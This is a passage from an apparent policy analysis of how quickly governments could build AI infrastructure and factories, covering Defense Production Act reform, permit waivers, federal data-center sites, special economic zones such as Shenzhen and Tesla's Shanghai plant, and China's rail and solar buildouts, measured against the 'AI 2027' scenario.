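Defenders answer that markets do not keep enough capacity for rare emergencies, and that the government needs a way to pay for it. In a Hudson Institute memo, *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, Schadlow (2025) argues for reforming the act rather than abolishing it. She credits it with filling gaps in particular emergencies but finds that its record of making lasting improvements to the defense industry is mixed.

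The surges fit Schadlow's assessment fairly well. Ratings and federal contracts helped most when someone already knew how to make the product, and least when an industry had to grow from a small base. But the failures do not prove Grabow's wider case. The mistake at Mesquite, an Army project, was choosing the wrong equipment, and private companies make such mistakes too.

Some of the trouble is also administrative. Members of Congress questioned whether FEMA could run the act during the pandemic, and the agency acknowledged that it might not have had enough trained staff. In 2009, Congress had created a committee to coordinate the act across the government and told the president to appoint a director for it, but no president ever did.

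### H.R. 7688

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would renew the law until September 30, 2031, and address some of its critics' objections. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026. In June, Warren Davidson, the Republican who introduced it, offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

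Under the bill's limits on allocation, the president could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only when addressing a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The controls could last no more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days if he reports to Congress that it is essential.

The Congressional Research Service reads the emergency condition as applying to all of Title I. But the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), puts the condition in the subsection on civilian distribution, so on a narrower reading the Pentagon could keep rating its ordinary contracts without an emergency. Under either reading, the condition would do little to constrain the president, because he declares national emergencies himself. The time limit would matter more in an AGI mobilization, which might need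 to redirect chips or copper for several years.

On Title III, the bill would cap government shareholdings acquired under the act at 15% of a company and limit each subsidy to a year unless the president justifies a short renewal. It would end the waiver presidents have used so often, but also the requirement that Congress approve purchases and subsidies above the threshold. Officials would instead have to notify Congress of spending above $100 million. The fund could carry $2 billion from one year to the next, rather than $750 million.

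Unlike the current act, the bill would also let the president waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of critical minerals and critical technologies, and permits for the infrastructure needed to produce or refine them. Mines and refineries would be the obvious beneficiaries. Chip plants and robot factories might qualify too, depending on how officials interpret the bill's definition of critical technology.

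The Congressional Research Service points out that the bill does not define which regulations are relevant or which permits the president could waive. Courts might decide that a power to waive regulations does not extend to statutory duties, such as the basic requirement for environmental review. State and local permits would also be a problem. The clause is therefore much narrower than the suspension of "red tape" in *AI 2027*, and any broad use of it would probably be challenged in court.

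H.R. 7688 had no companion bill in the Senate by August. The House passed its defense bill in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). If H.R. 7688 does not pass by early January, it will expire with this Congress and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Two of them are Democrats, whose party will then be in the majority.

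## Waiving permits for data centers, power and factories in the United States

The Defense Production Act contains no general power to waive permits. A president who wanted data centers and robot factories within months could use other powers to suspend a few requirements, but would need Congress, a state government or a county board to suspend most of the others.

### Who approves what

The best-known requirement is environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970. Before a federal agency issues a permit, leases land or funds a project, it must study the environmental effects. It writes a short environmental assessment or, if the effects could be significant, a longer environmental impact statement. A company that builds on private land and needs no federal money or permit does not go through NEPA, but it still needs other approvals.

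| Approval | Who grants it | What a president can suspend | Who else could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental review (NEPA) | The federal agency that permits, funds or hosts the project | Nothing outright; agencies can shorten reviews in an emergency | Congress |
| Air permit (Clean Air Act) | Usually a state or local agency | Limits on toxic pollutants, for two years at a time, if the technology to meet them is unavailable and national security requires it | Congress |
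| Wetlands permit (Clean Water Act) | Army Corps of Engineers, with a state water-quality certificate | Nothing outright; the Corps has emergency procedures | Congress |
| Endangered species consultation | Federal wildlife agencies | A cabinet-level committee can grant exemptions, and must do so if the defense secretary finds that national security requires it | Congress |
| Grid connection | Utility or grid operator, under state or federal regulators | Nothing outright; in an emergency the energy secretary can order plants to run (Federal Power Act, section 202(c)) | Regulators, a state or Congress |
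| Power plant site | Usually a state commission | Nothing | The state, or Congress by overriding state law |
| Zoning and building permits | City or county | Nothing on private land; he can offer federal land, where local zoning usually does not apply | City, county, state or Congress |

The president's own powers mostly let him relax the rules for existing plants. None lets him approve a new power plant or connect a data center to the grid.

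### The border-barrier waivers

Congress once gave an official nearly the power the scenarios assume. In 1996 it authorized extra fencing near San Diego, but in 2004 the California Coastal Commission objected to the last stretch. In May 2005 Congress attached the REAL ID Act to an emergency spending bill. The act lets the homeland security secretary waive any legal requirement that he judges, in his sole discretion, would keep border barriers from being built quickly.

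A waiver takes effect when the department publishes it. Opponents can raise only constitutional claims, must sue within 60 days, and can appeal only by asking the Supreme Court to hear the case. Michael Chertoff, then the secretary, had used the power five times by April 2008. His largest waiver set aside more than 30 federal laws, and related state and local rules, for about 470 miles of border.

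The waiver power worked fastest in Arizona's San Pedro conservation area. On October 10, 2007, a federal judge halted fence construction there because the environmental assessment looked inadequate. Sixteen days later, Chertoff waived NEPA and about 20 other laws, and work resumed. The same judge upheld the waiver in December, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal the following June. Courts also rejected the challenges to the waivers issued during President Trump's first term.

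At San Pedro, the government already had a design, a contractor and the land. Construction took longer to start where the government still had to arrange contracts.

| Project | Waiver | Start of construction | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calexico, California, about 2 miles | September 2017 | February 2018, after 5 months | October 2018, after 13 months |
| San Diego, about 14 miles | August 2017 | June 2018, after 10 months | Summer 2019, after about 2 years |

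Both projects replaced existing fences on land the government controlled. In Texas, where much of the border is private land, officials had to negotiate with owners or take them to court, because a waiver cannot remove the constitutional duty to pay for property. Congress also refused Trump the sum he wanted for barriers, and in 2019 he declared a national emergency to divert military funds, which led to more lawsuits.

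The government had built about 458 miles of border barrier by January 2021, 41 months after the San Diego waiver. Roughly four-fifths of it replaced older barriers. During the previous campaign, total barrier length rose from about 120 miles in 2005 to about 630 by mid-2009.

A waiver law for AI infrastructure could be as broad as the border law, because Congress can override state and local rules as well as federal ones. But a steel fence needs no gas turbines, water supply or grid connection, so AI infrastructure would probably take longer to build after a waiver than the border fence did.

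### The data center order and emergency reviews

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order on permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts for AI, and for the power lines, power plants and chip factories that serve them. The order, which waived no statute, directed agencies to find more categories of projects that they could exempt from detailed review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost did not trigger NEPA. It also directed them to revise air and water rules and to offer federal land.

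An order of this kind can save time on permitting steps that a federal agency controls, but it does little for a company waiting for a county zoning vote. Changes to regulations also take months, and opponents can challenge them in court.

The Interior Department had gone further in April 2025, citing the national energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day in office. Under its emergency procedures, staff would finish environmental assessments in about 14 days and impact statements in about 28, but solar and wind projects did not qualify. In May the department approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. The company broke ground about six months later, in November, even though the site was an old mine with existing underground workings.

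NEPA remains in force during an energy emergency, so a court could find that a two-week review was too short for a large gas plant. The border law removed that risk by limiting lawsuits, which an agency cannot do on its own.

### Federal land for AI

In April 2025, the Energy Department offered land at 16 of its sites for AI data centers. They are the closest thing in current American policy to the zones in *AI 2027*. The government owns the land, the administration describes AI as a national priority, and several sites have power lines and roads left over from nuclear weapons work. The table shows how far four of the sites have progressed.

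| Site | Plan | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW data center, 2 GW of gas power and 2.6 GW of batteries | Department chose Brookfield as developer in July 2026; completion in 2031 or 2032 |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 GW data center and 9.2 GW of gas power | Department announced the partnership in March 2026; planning of power line routes has begun |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW data center and about 2 GW of on-site power | Department chose Amentum for lease negotiations in July 2026 |
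| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Two possible sites | Department was not accepting the proposals it had solicited, as of August 2026 |

At the Paducah site in Kentucky, 15 months passed between the first offer of land and the choice of a developer. According to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026), the Department of Energy expects construction to finish in 2031, and state regulators must still approve the power supply agreement. Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* quotes a joint statement by the partners that gives 2032 for the full campus and credits the site's existing transmission, water supply and roads with speeding up the start of work. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) estimates that the project will create about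 8,000 construction jobs, which the developers will have to fill in rural western Kentucky.

The Savannah River project is at an earlier stage. The department asked for proposals in September 2025 and chose Amentum ten months later. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reports that the company still has to negotiate a lease, obtain permits and pass safety and security reviews. Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reports that the department promoted the Oak Ridge sites in October 2025 but then shifted its attention to Kentucky and Ohio.

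If the schedule holds, the Paducah project will take more than six years from offer to completion, compared with three months for the zones in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The administration could move faster in a real emergency, and part of a campus can open before the rest. But so far, free land and a friendly administration have led only to agreements and lease talks.

### Building first in Memphis

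Elon Musk's company xAI instead converted a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data center, so it did not have to find a site or put up the main building. It announced the project in June 2024 and, by its own account, had 100,000 chips running after 122 days of work. Jensen Huang praised this project in the remark that *AI 2027* cites.

The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. It ran them without an air permit, arguing that temporary equipment on site for less than a year did not need one, and the county health department agreed. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted as many as 35 turbines in aerial photographs and argued that the Clean Air Act required a permit before the company installed them. Residents of the mostly Black neighborhoods nearby already lived with heavy industrial pollution.

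xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. The health department issued it in July, after the civil rights group NAACP had announced that it intended to sue. The permit therefore took about six months, longer than the first phase of construction.

As in Memphis, a company can build faster without a formal waiver if local officials read the rules generously. But a national buildout could hardly rely on every county doing the same. The leniency also may not last, and a company that builds first risks having to remove equipment or pay penalties later.

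### Texas stops approving connections

Texas had been one of the easiest states to build in. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told state regulators and ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid, to stop approving data center connections until they completed an audit (Webb 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). ERCOT suspended its first group study of large power users the same day. It also barred new data centers of 75 megawatts or more from switching on.

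Abbott added a second pause on September 21, telling the state's environmental agency to hold back data center permits. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, some construction permits went through anyway, and the agency shut down its electronic filing system and asked for paper applications.

The environmental agency began issuing permits again in mid-November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign as of November 28 that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. A data center can therefore have every environmental permit and still lack power. The two audit reports are due on December 10, and regulators plan to discuss them a week later.

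The Texas queue also shows that the number of stalled projects can greatly overstate what would be built. In August it held more than 1,800 requests totaling over 474 gigawatts, about five times the Texas grid's record demand. In September ERCOT put 204 projects with 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects with 302 gigawatts from the group study. Many developers file requests in several places and build in one, so ending the pause would produce far less than 474 gigawatts of data centers.

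Public opposition seems likely to keep data center permits in dispute. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that she promised an immediate moratorium on data centers until lawmakers could write stricter rules. In Virginia, Loudoun County's board voted in September to pause new data center applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

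### The October emergency order

The federal government can also use its emergency powers to put other electricity users ahead of AI. On October 11, 2026, PJM, which runs the grid for more than 65 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., asked the Energy Department for help. Warm weather had raised demand while many plants were closed for maintenance, and PJM expected to come within 900 megawatts of its minimum reserve. The next day, Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed an order covering October 13 to 16.

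The order let PJM run certain power plants beyond their usual limits. PJM could also tell data centers, factories and other large customers to use their backup generators, as a last resort before planned blackouts. Infobae's *EEUU declaró la emergencia eléctrica en 13 estados y Washington D.C* (2026) lists exceptions for hospitals, emergency call centers, air traffic control, national defense and similar facilities, but not for ordinary AI data centers.

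Wright answered PJM's request in one day. He could act that quickly because section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the energy secretary short-term authority over existing equipment, and his order did not require anyone to build anything. Courts have begun to limit even this power. In September a federal appeals court struck down an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open, calling the statute "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop" (Hayek, 2026, *Energy Department Orders PJM To Dispatch Units, Backup Power Through Mid-October*).

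The division of authority between Washington and the states also limits longer-term solutions. PJM proposed connecting large users without matching new power supply if they agreed to cut their use before an emergency. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected the plan on October 9, partly because it would intrude on state authority over retail rates, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*.

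### A new permitting law

Congress has now changed the federal part of the permitting system through the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Two Republican and two Democratic senators announced agreement on the bill on September 30, 2026. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1. Trump signed it on December 3, as CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports.

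The permitting bill was signed nine weeks after its text was published, with an election in between. But the senators had been negotiating since early in the Congress that began in January 2025, and lawmakers had argued about permitting for years before that.

NEPA already set the bill's best-known deadlines of two years for an impact statement and one year for an assessment, as National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026) points out. The bill as introduced added deadlines for the steps before and after the review. An agency would have 60 days to decide whether an application was complete and another 60 to decide what kind of review it needed. After an impact statement, federal agencies would have up to 120 days to decide on the remaining permits. A project that used all the time allowed would wait about 32 months.

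The bill's changes to lawsuits may matter more. Opponents had up to six years to challenge a NEPA review, but the bill cut this to 150 days and sent the cases straight to appeals courts. If a court finds a review inadequate, the agency generally gets up to 180 days to correct it, and construction can continue in the meantime. Developers therefore have less reason to fear that a judge will stop a half-built plant.

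The act also restricts the government's ability to revoke approvals. Democrats wanted this because the Trump administration, citing national security, suspended five offshore wind projects in December 2025. Judges later let the projects proceed. The restriction will also protect gas plants and pipelines that Trump approves. Senate negotiators narrowed it to projects with final approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026).

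Supporters of the act, including labor unions and both fossil fuel and clean energy companies, expect it to make electricity cheaper and the grid stronger. Many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it because it weakens reviews that protect wildlife, water and historic sites and gives the public less say. In KIOS's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026), Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, said each side was betting that its own kind of project would win.

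The act would help an AI mobilization, but only modestly. It shortens federal reviews, limits lawsuits and narrows the grounds on which states can block projects under the Clean Water Act. It does not give the president a general power to set laws aside, and a county can still refuse to rezone a site. Data centers will also have to pay for the new generation and transmission they require. If H.R. 7688 passes, its permit waivers for critical minerals and technologies would add to the act's effect.

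### How much of the schedule is permits

Wright said in December that permitting was holding up more than a trillion dollars of projects. That total gives little indication of how much sooner any one project would open without permits. The Western Journal's *Green New Deal Lovers Beware* cites a Breakthrough Institute study of appeals court decisions from 2013 to 2022, in which NEPA lawsuits delayed energy projects by 3.9 years on average, although agencies won 71% of the cases. The study covers only cases that reached an appeals court, so the typical project's delay must be much shorter.

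At Paducah, a two-year impact statement followed by 120 days for other federal permits would take about 28 months, or around 40% of the five and a half to six years from the choice of developer to completion. A one-year assessment would reduce that share to about a quarter. These are upper estimates, because engineers can design the plant and order equipment during the review. In Memphis, the permit took six months and the first phase of construction took four months, so permitting would have taken up 60% of the schedule if xAI had waited for the permit before starting work.

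The value of a waiver therefore depends on how long the rest of the project takes. If permits take one year and construction then takes three, waiving the permits saves a quarter of the total time. If AI management cut construction time to a fifth, as *AI 2027* assumes for factory conversion, construction would take about seven months. Permits would then take up nearly two-thirds of a 19-month project, and there would be far more pressure to waive them.

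Much of the wait would remain even without permits. NEPA did not exist in the 1940s, but the Detroit tank arsenal still took eight months to produce its first tank, and the synthetic rubber industry took two years to replace prewar supplies.

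## Special economic zones: from decree to working factories

A special economic zone changes many rules at once, unlike a permit waiver, which removes one kind of obstacle. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, such zones go from announcement to operation in three months. Governments have created thousands of zones since the 1960s, and for a few of them there are good records of what happened between the decree and the first factories.

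### What a zone changes

According to the World Bank chapter *How Do SEZs and Industrial Clusters Drive China's Rapid Development?* (2010), a special economic zone usually has a boundary, a single administration, benefits for companies inside it, and a customs area where they import goods duty-free and follow simpler procedures.

The Shenzhen zone in southern China went further, as Wu (1996) describes in *The Creation and Evolution of China's Special Economic Zone Policy*. After a tax holiday of up to five years, foreign companies paid 15% tax on their profits. They could own a business outright, which they could not do elsewhere in China, and hire workers under a new contract system. The city could approve heavy-industry projects of up to $50 million without asking Beijing, while most Chinese cities had a limit of $10 million.

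These rules don't supply electricity, a port, parts makers or trained workers. A government can build some of these and hope to attract the others, and this work takes up most of the time between a decree and large-scale output.

### Shenzhen, 1979 to 1990

Legal approval came quickly. On January 6, 1979, China's transport ministry and Guangdong province proposed that China Merchants, a state company based in Hong Kong, build an industrial zone at Shekou, on the nearby coast. Vice Premier Li Xiannian agreed on January 31. According to Shenzhen Government's *Shekou Industrial Zone* (2023), he offered the company a whole peninsula. Yuan Geng, the company's executive, took only 2.14 square kilometers because a larger site would cost too much and do more damage if it failed. Workers began blasting in July.

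The much larger Shenzhen zone, at 327.5 square kilometers, took longer. China's national legislature approved it and three other zones in August 1980, according to Invest in China's *40 years on, Shenzhen still China's reform and opening-up paragon*.

Shenzhen then had to build almost everything a factory needs. It was a town of just over 20,000 people with a few repair workshops, fertilizer plants and crop-processing plants. The army sent 1,041 engineers in September 1979 and nearly 20,000 more by the autumn of 1982, according to the Shenzhen government. Planning continued during construction. A team of 108 experts began feasibility studies in late 1980, and *Notes on a Visit to the Shenzhen SEZ* (1983) records that other experts had not yet reviewed the resulting plan in April 1983.

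In April 1988, city officials gave Polish visitors a summary of the spending, available in translation as the Wilson Center's *Main Points for the Information* (1988). In eight years the city had spent 10.4 billion yuan on construction and grown from 3 to 50 square kilometers. The state had directly invested 300 million yuan, less than 3% of the total. The rest came mostly from foreign investors, other Chinese provinces, loans, and local revenue that Beijing let the city keep.

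Foreign money arrived quickly, and in 1981 Shenzhen received half of all foreign direct investment in China. But much of it went into property. Wu describes a real estate boom by mid-1981, ended by a slump in Hong Kong, and then a wave of hotel building. In 1985 manufacturing was still mostly simple processing, and traders were making easy profits by reselling duty-free imports inland. Central leaders considered the zone expensive and corrupt. For 1986 they cut its infrastructure budget by a third, restricted bank lending and set targets that favored export industry.

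Approvals also stayed slow. Foreign investors needed four months to two years to get a contract through several authorities. Shenzhen did not introduce a one-stop procedure until 1993, more than 12 years after the zone was established.

Shenzhen's industry still grew fast. Industrial output was about 60 million yuan in 1979, and a confidential Hong Kong paper, *Report on visit to the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone* (1988), puts it at 5.76 billion in 1987. (The city's own briefing gives 7.76 billion.) By the lower figure, output doubled about every 15 months over those eight years. By 1987, 1,580 industrial enterprises employed more than 200,000 people and exported 53% of what they made.

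Shenzhen's early industrial growth is the closest precedent for the zone economy in *AI 2027*, which doubles in about a year. The precedent is weaker than it looks because the growth figures include inflation and the zone started with only a handful of workshops. Shenzhen also drew its money, machines and workers from outside rather than reproducing itself, and its population grew to 520,000. Growth slowed as industry became larger. Between 1985 and 1990, industrial value added (output minus purchased inputs) grew about 45% a year, a doubling time of nearly two years. In a companion chapter of the World Bank volume, Yuan, Guo and colleagues calculate that Shenzhen took nine years to add its first 10 billion yuan of annual industrial output.

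The four zones of 1980 had similar privileges, but their economies grew at very different rates. From 1980 to 1984 Shenzhen's economy grew 58% a year, Zhuhai's 32%, Xiamen's 13% and Shantou's 9%. Shantou grew slightly slower than the country as a whole, which averaged about 10%. Shenzhen had the best location, across a narrow river from Hong Kong, where manufacturers were short of land and labor.

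### Tesla in Shanghai

Tesla built its first Chinese car plant at Lingang, a manufacturing district on the coast southeast of Shanghai. The dates below come from Chinese press and government accounts and from Denain and Rivière's estimate that trial production began eight months after groundbreaking.

| Step | Date | Time since agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the city | July 2018 | Start |
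| Land | October 2018 | 3 months |
| Groundbreaking | January 7, 2019 | 6 months |
| Trial production | September or October 2019 | 14 to 15 months |
| Production of a second model, the Model Y | End of 2020 | About 29 months |

Constructing the building took 168 working days, according to Caixin Global (2021), but reaching volume production took longer. China Daily's *Tesla's $7b Shanghai plant begins trial production* gave a first-phase target of 250,000 cars a year, rising to 500,000 in two to three years. The plant sold roughly 140,000 cars in 2020 and about 484,000 in 2021, according to the China Passenger Car Association, so Tesla came close to its full planned output about three years after the agreement. That is very fast for a car factory, but the often-quoted eight months cover only the time from groundbreaking to trial cars.

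Public authorities removed several obstacles to Tesla's Shanghai factory. Shortly before the deal, China changed its rule requiring foreign carmakers to work with a local partner (That's, *Elon Musk Returns to Shanghai for Groundbreaking of China's First Tesla Factory*). Tesla paid about 958 million yuan ($140 million) for the land. According to its 2019 annual report, it also received a reduced tax rate of 15% and large loans from Chinese banks. In return, it had to invest 14 billion yuan within five years and pay 2.2 billion yuan a year in taxes from the end of 2023, or give back the land.

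Special zone status explains little of this speed. China created the Lin-gang Special Area, with its own tax and customs rules, in August 2019, when the main building was already up. Tesla's main advantage was the site. According to Meet in Shanghai, a city website, the area had more than 20 makers of cars and car parts at the time of the groundbreaking. Shanghai also had one of the world's largest ports and plenty of experienced construction firms. Shenzhen had none of this in 1979. Beijing had placed its zones away from major industrial centers so that a failed experiment would do little harm.

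Tesla was also copying a car it already made in California, and at first it could import parts that Chinese suppliers did not yet make. Shenzhen's officials had to find hundreds of companies, each with its own product, while still working out what a foreign company could legally do.

Tesla's next plant in Lingang, a battery factory, made its first product nine months after the company got the land, compared with 12 months for the car plant, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory officially goes into operation* (2025). By then Tesla knew the city, the builders and many of the suppliers.

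### How often zones succeed

Shenzhen and Lingang are famous because they worked, but *How Do SEZs and Industrial Clusters Drive China's Rapid Development?* acknowledges that many other zones did not. It argues that a zone needs a very capable government and working markets, at least inside its boundary.

India approved far more zones than it put into operation. It passed a zone law in 2005, hoping to repeat China's success. By March 2014, eight years after the law took effect, the government had formally approved 576 zones and completed the legal process for 392, but only 152 were operating, according to India's national auditor. Some developers had used the program mainly to acquire land.

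Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong (2019) studied 346 zones in 22 emerging economies, using their brightness in nighttime satellite images as a measure of economic activity. Zones near large markets and in countries with some existing industry tended to do better, while generous tax breaks made little difference. Growth was hard to sustain. Brightness is a crude measure, since a warehouse can be as bright as a factory, but these results fit the contrast between Shenzhen and Shantou.

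Even successful zone programs usually start slowly. In a World Bank study of African zones, Farole (2011) notes that the Chinese and Malaysian programs took five to ten years to gather pace. Zones in South Korea and Taiwan were faster, according to Wu, and filled up soon after opening. Both governments already had export policies that worked, and Wu thinks these policies made the zones successful, not the other way around.

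China's later zones produced results sooner. Lu, Wang and Zhu (2019) compared areas inside Chinese zones with similar areas outside them and found that output was roughly 50% higher two years after a zone opened. Most of the gain came from companies moving in or starting up. By the mid-2000s, China had suppliers, highways and officials with 25 years of practice, so a new zone could fill quickly. Some of the gain may have come at the expense of other places, because a company that moves into a zone adds to national output only if it produces more there.

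### American and British plans

The most detailed American proposal is for data centers rather than factories. In *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes federal zones for AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each. An official with authority over AI infrastructure would choose areas with useful assets, such as federal land, nuclear sites and coal plants about to close. Of the four Energy Department sites with published progress, only Portsmouth in Ohio has plans on that scale.

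Fist would use the Defense Production Act to move the zones' orders for transformers and gas turbines to the front of manufacturers' queues, and to lend money for new kinds of power plant. In return, AI companies would have to protect their systems against foreign intelligence services. He argues that they now underinvest in security because each fears falling behind its rivals, so a condition that applies to all of them would let each company be careful without losing ground.

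The plan's legal basis is weaker. Fist wants to waive environmental review using a clause in Title III that lets the government act "without regard" to some other laws. That clause covers government purchases and sales, and opponents would certainly challenge its use to exempt a private data center. He also proposes emergency procedures and national security exemptions, which have a stronger legal basis but apply more narrowly. Leasing federal land for the zones would also bring the projects under NEPA.

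The other limit is physical supply, which priority ratings would not increase. Fist reports lead times of one to two years for large transformers and cites reports that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, has sold its production beyond 2030.

"Freedom cities" are a broader idea. While campaigning in March 2023, Donald Trump proposed a contest to charter up to ten new cities on federal land. Advocacy groups have since suggested using such cities to exempt companies from federal rules, such as those on drug trials and nuclear reactors. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that these groups were drafting legislation. A president could offer land for a new city, but exempting its residents and companies from federal statutes would take an act of Congress. A new city on empty land would also have Shenzhen's disadvantages without its cheap labor or its proximity to Hong Kong.

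Britain has gone further than either American proposal. In January 2025 the government announced AI Growth Zones, where data centers would get help with planning permission and grid connections. It named Culham in Oxfordshire as the first zone, which would start with 100 megawatts and might grow to 500. It added a zone in northeast England in September 2025, two in Wales that November and one in Lanarkshire, Scotland, in January 2026.

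Culham still had no working AI data center when the government named Lanarkshire as a zone, a year after the first announcement. The program asks for zones that can reach at least 500 megawatts by 2030, which allows about five years. In some of the later zones, as at Lingang, the project came before the designation. Companies had already built or planned data centers there, so any early capacity would be little evidence of the designation's effect.

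### From one factory to a network

Governments can create a zone within weeks. Shekou went from proposal to approval in 25 days, although the Chinese leadership faced no courts or elections. A single large factory can also be built quickly in a place like Lingang, but three months after its agreement with Shanghai, Tesla had only acquired the land. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the zones are already fitted out and running at that point, which would be possible only if they used converted plants.

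No zone has produced a network of new factories on anything like this schedule. Denain and Rivière estimate from the floor space of existing plants that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and some 40,000 construction workers to build them. Making a million robots a month would take about 24 factories. They could all open within a year or so of groundbreaking if each went up as fast as Tesla's plant in Shanghai, but Tesla had the attention of a whole city government there, and most of its suppliers were already in business. Two dozen such projects at once would compete for the same builders and equipment, and would need many new parts factories.

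A government that wanted robots quickly would do better to draw its zones around existing car and electronics districts than to build on empty land. The American proposals are mostly for sites with spare land and power, which suit data centers. Robot factories would also need suppliers like those around Detroit or Shanghai, where residents, landowners and local governments may object to a zone.

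## China's buildouts in rail, solar, batteries and shipbuilding

Since the early 2000s, China has expanded whole industries across many provinces at once, which is closer to what the AGI scenarios describe than the growth of a single zone. The best-known cases are high-speed rail, solar power, batteries and shipbuilding, and China now leads the world in all four. The country was at peace throughout, so these cases show what it can do with money and political priority but no emergency.

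### High-speed rail

In 2004 the State Council, China's cabinet, approved a plan for 12,000 km of high-speed rail by 2020. Lawrence, Bullock and Liu (2019), in *China's High-Speed Rail Development*, attribute much of the speed of later construction to this plan, which officials enlarged but otherwise rarely changed.

Engineers tested the technology on two sections of line that opened in 2003 and 2006. Manufacturers imported the first trains or built them under technology transfer agreements with European and Japanese companies, then adapted the designs. In 2008 two ministries organized 25 universities and more than 10,000 engineers and technicians to develop a Chinese train, the Fuxing, which entered service in 2017.

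The first 350 km/h line opened between Beijing and Tianjin in August 2008. By then, provinces wanted their railways sooner, and the central government wanted to protect the economy from the global financial crisis. Planners raised the 2020 target to 16,000 km. Spending on rail construction rose from about 340 billion yuan in 2008 to about 700 billion in 2010. The ministry could spend the money quickly because it already had routes, designs and builders.

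Officials began planning the Beijing–Shanghai railway in the early 1990s and argued for years over whether to use ordinary track or magnetic levitation. Construction started in April 2008, after nearly two decades of planning, and the 1,318 km line opened 38 months later, in June 2011.

Three weeks later, two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, in eastern China, killing 40 people. Investigators blamed badly designed signaling equipment and officials who had approved it without proper checks. The government lowered train speeds and temporarily stopped approving new lines. Construction spending fell by about a third in 2011, although the crash was only part of the reason. The railway minister had lost his job in a corruption case that February, and lenders were worried about the ministry's debts.

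The World Bank (2010) expected China to have 13,000 km of high-speed rail by 2012. The network was about 9,400 km long at the end of that year and passed 13,000 km in 2014. It exceeded 50,000 km in 2025, five years later than a ministry forecast reported by Beijing Review (2010). But China met its original target of 12,000 km about six years early.

Network length exaggerates how much construction sped up, because each year's total includes all the earlier lines. China opened about 2,000 km of line in 2009 and about 5,500 km in 2019, the record year, so the length opened each year grew by only 1.1x a year.

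The state railway company owed more than 6 trillion yuan (about $860 billion) at the end of 2023. Busy lines such as Beijing–Shanghai make money, while many in the poorer west do not.

### Solar power

Private companies and city governments built China's solar panel industry before Beijing did much to encourage the panels' use in China. Suntech, which started in Wuxi in 2001 with money from the city, sold mainly to Europe. When European demand weakened, the national government created a market at home by introducing a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for solar electricity, in 2011. Annual installations rose from about 0.5 GW in 2010 to about 11 GW in 2013. Suntech's main subsidiary still went bankrupt in 2013, and competitors took over its customers.

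The largest increase came a decade later. China installed 87 GW in 2022, 217 GW in 2023 and 277 GW in 2024, according to pv magazine's *China hits 277.17 GW of new PV installations in 2024* (2025). At the start of 2024, the industry association had predicted at most 220 GW for the year. The official installation figures measure the power a plant can send to the grid. Bernreuter Research's *China drives up annual PV installations to over 340 GW in 2024* estimates that the panels installed that year had a total capacity of about 333 GW.

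Solar installations reached a record 315 GW in 2025 but were spread unevenly over the year, according to TaiyangNews' *China installed over 315 GW AC new solar PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Developers hurried to finish projects before June, when market prices replaced guaranteed prices for new projects. They connected 93 GW in May, about twice as much as in April, but less than 13 GW in October.

The slump continued into 2026. China installed 111 GW of solar in the first nine months, down from 240 GW a year earlier (pv magazine, *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound*, 2026). Xiao (2026), in *China's new PV installations plunge 51% year-on-year in January–April*, attributes the decline to falling panel prices, investors waiting to see what would happen, and a grid with little room for more solar power.

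Solar manufacturing capacity had grown even faster than installations. By 2024 factories could make more than 1,000 GW of panels a year but produced about 590 GW, and the price fell below the cost of production. The largest manufacturers lost billions of dollars and cut about a third of their jobs.

Chinese officials call such ruinous competition "involution", and in July 2025 President Xi Jinping's economic commission called for an end to it. Makers of polysilicon, the raw material for panels, set up a company that December to buy and close surplus plants. A month later, the antitrust regulator warned them against fixing prices and output. Local governments also have reasons to resist closures, because the plants employ their residents and owe money to local banks.

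### Batteries

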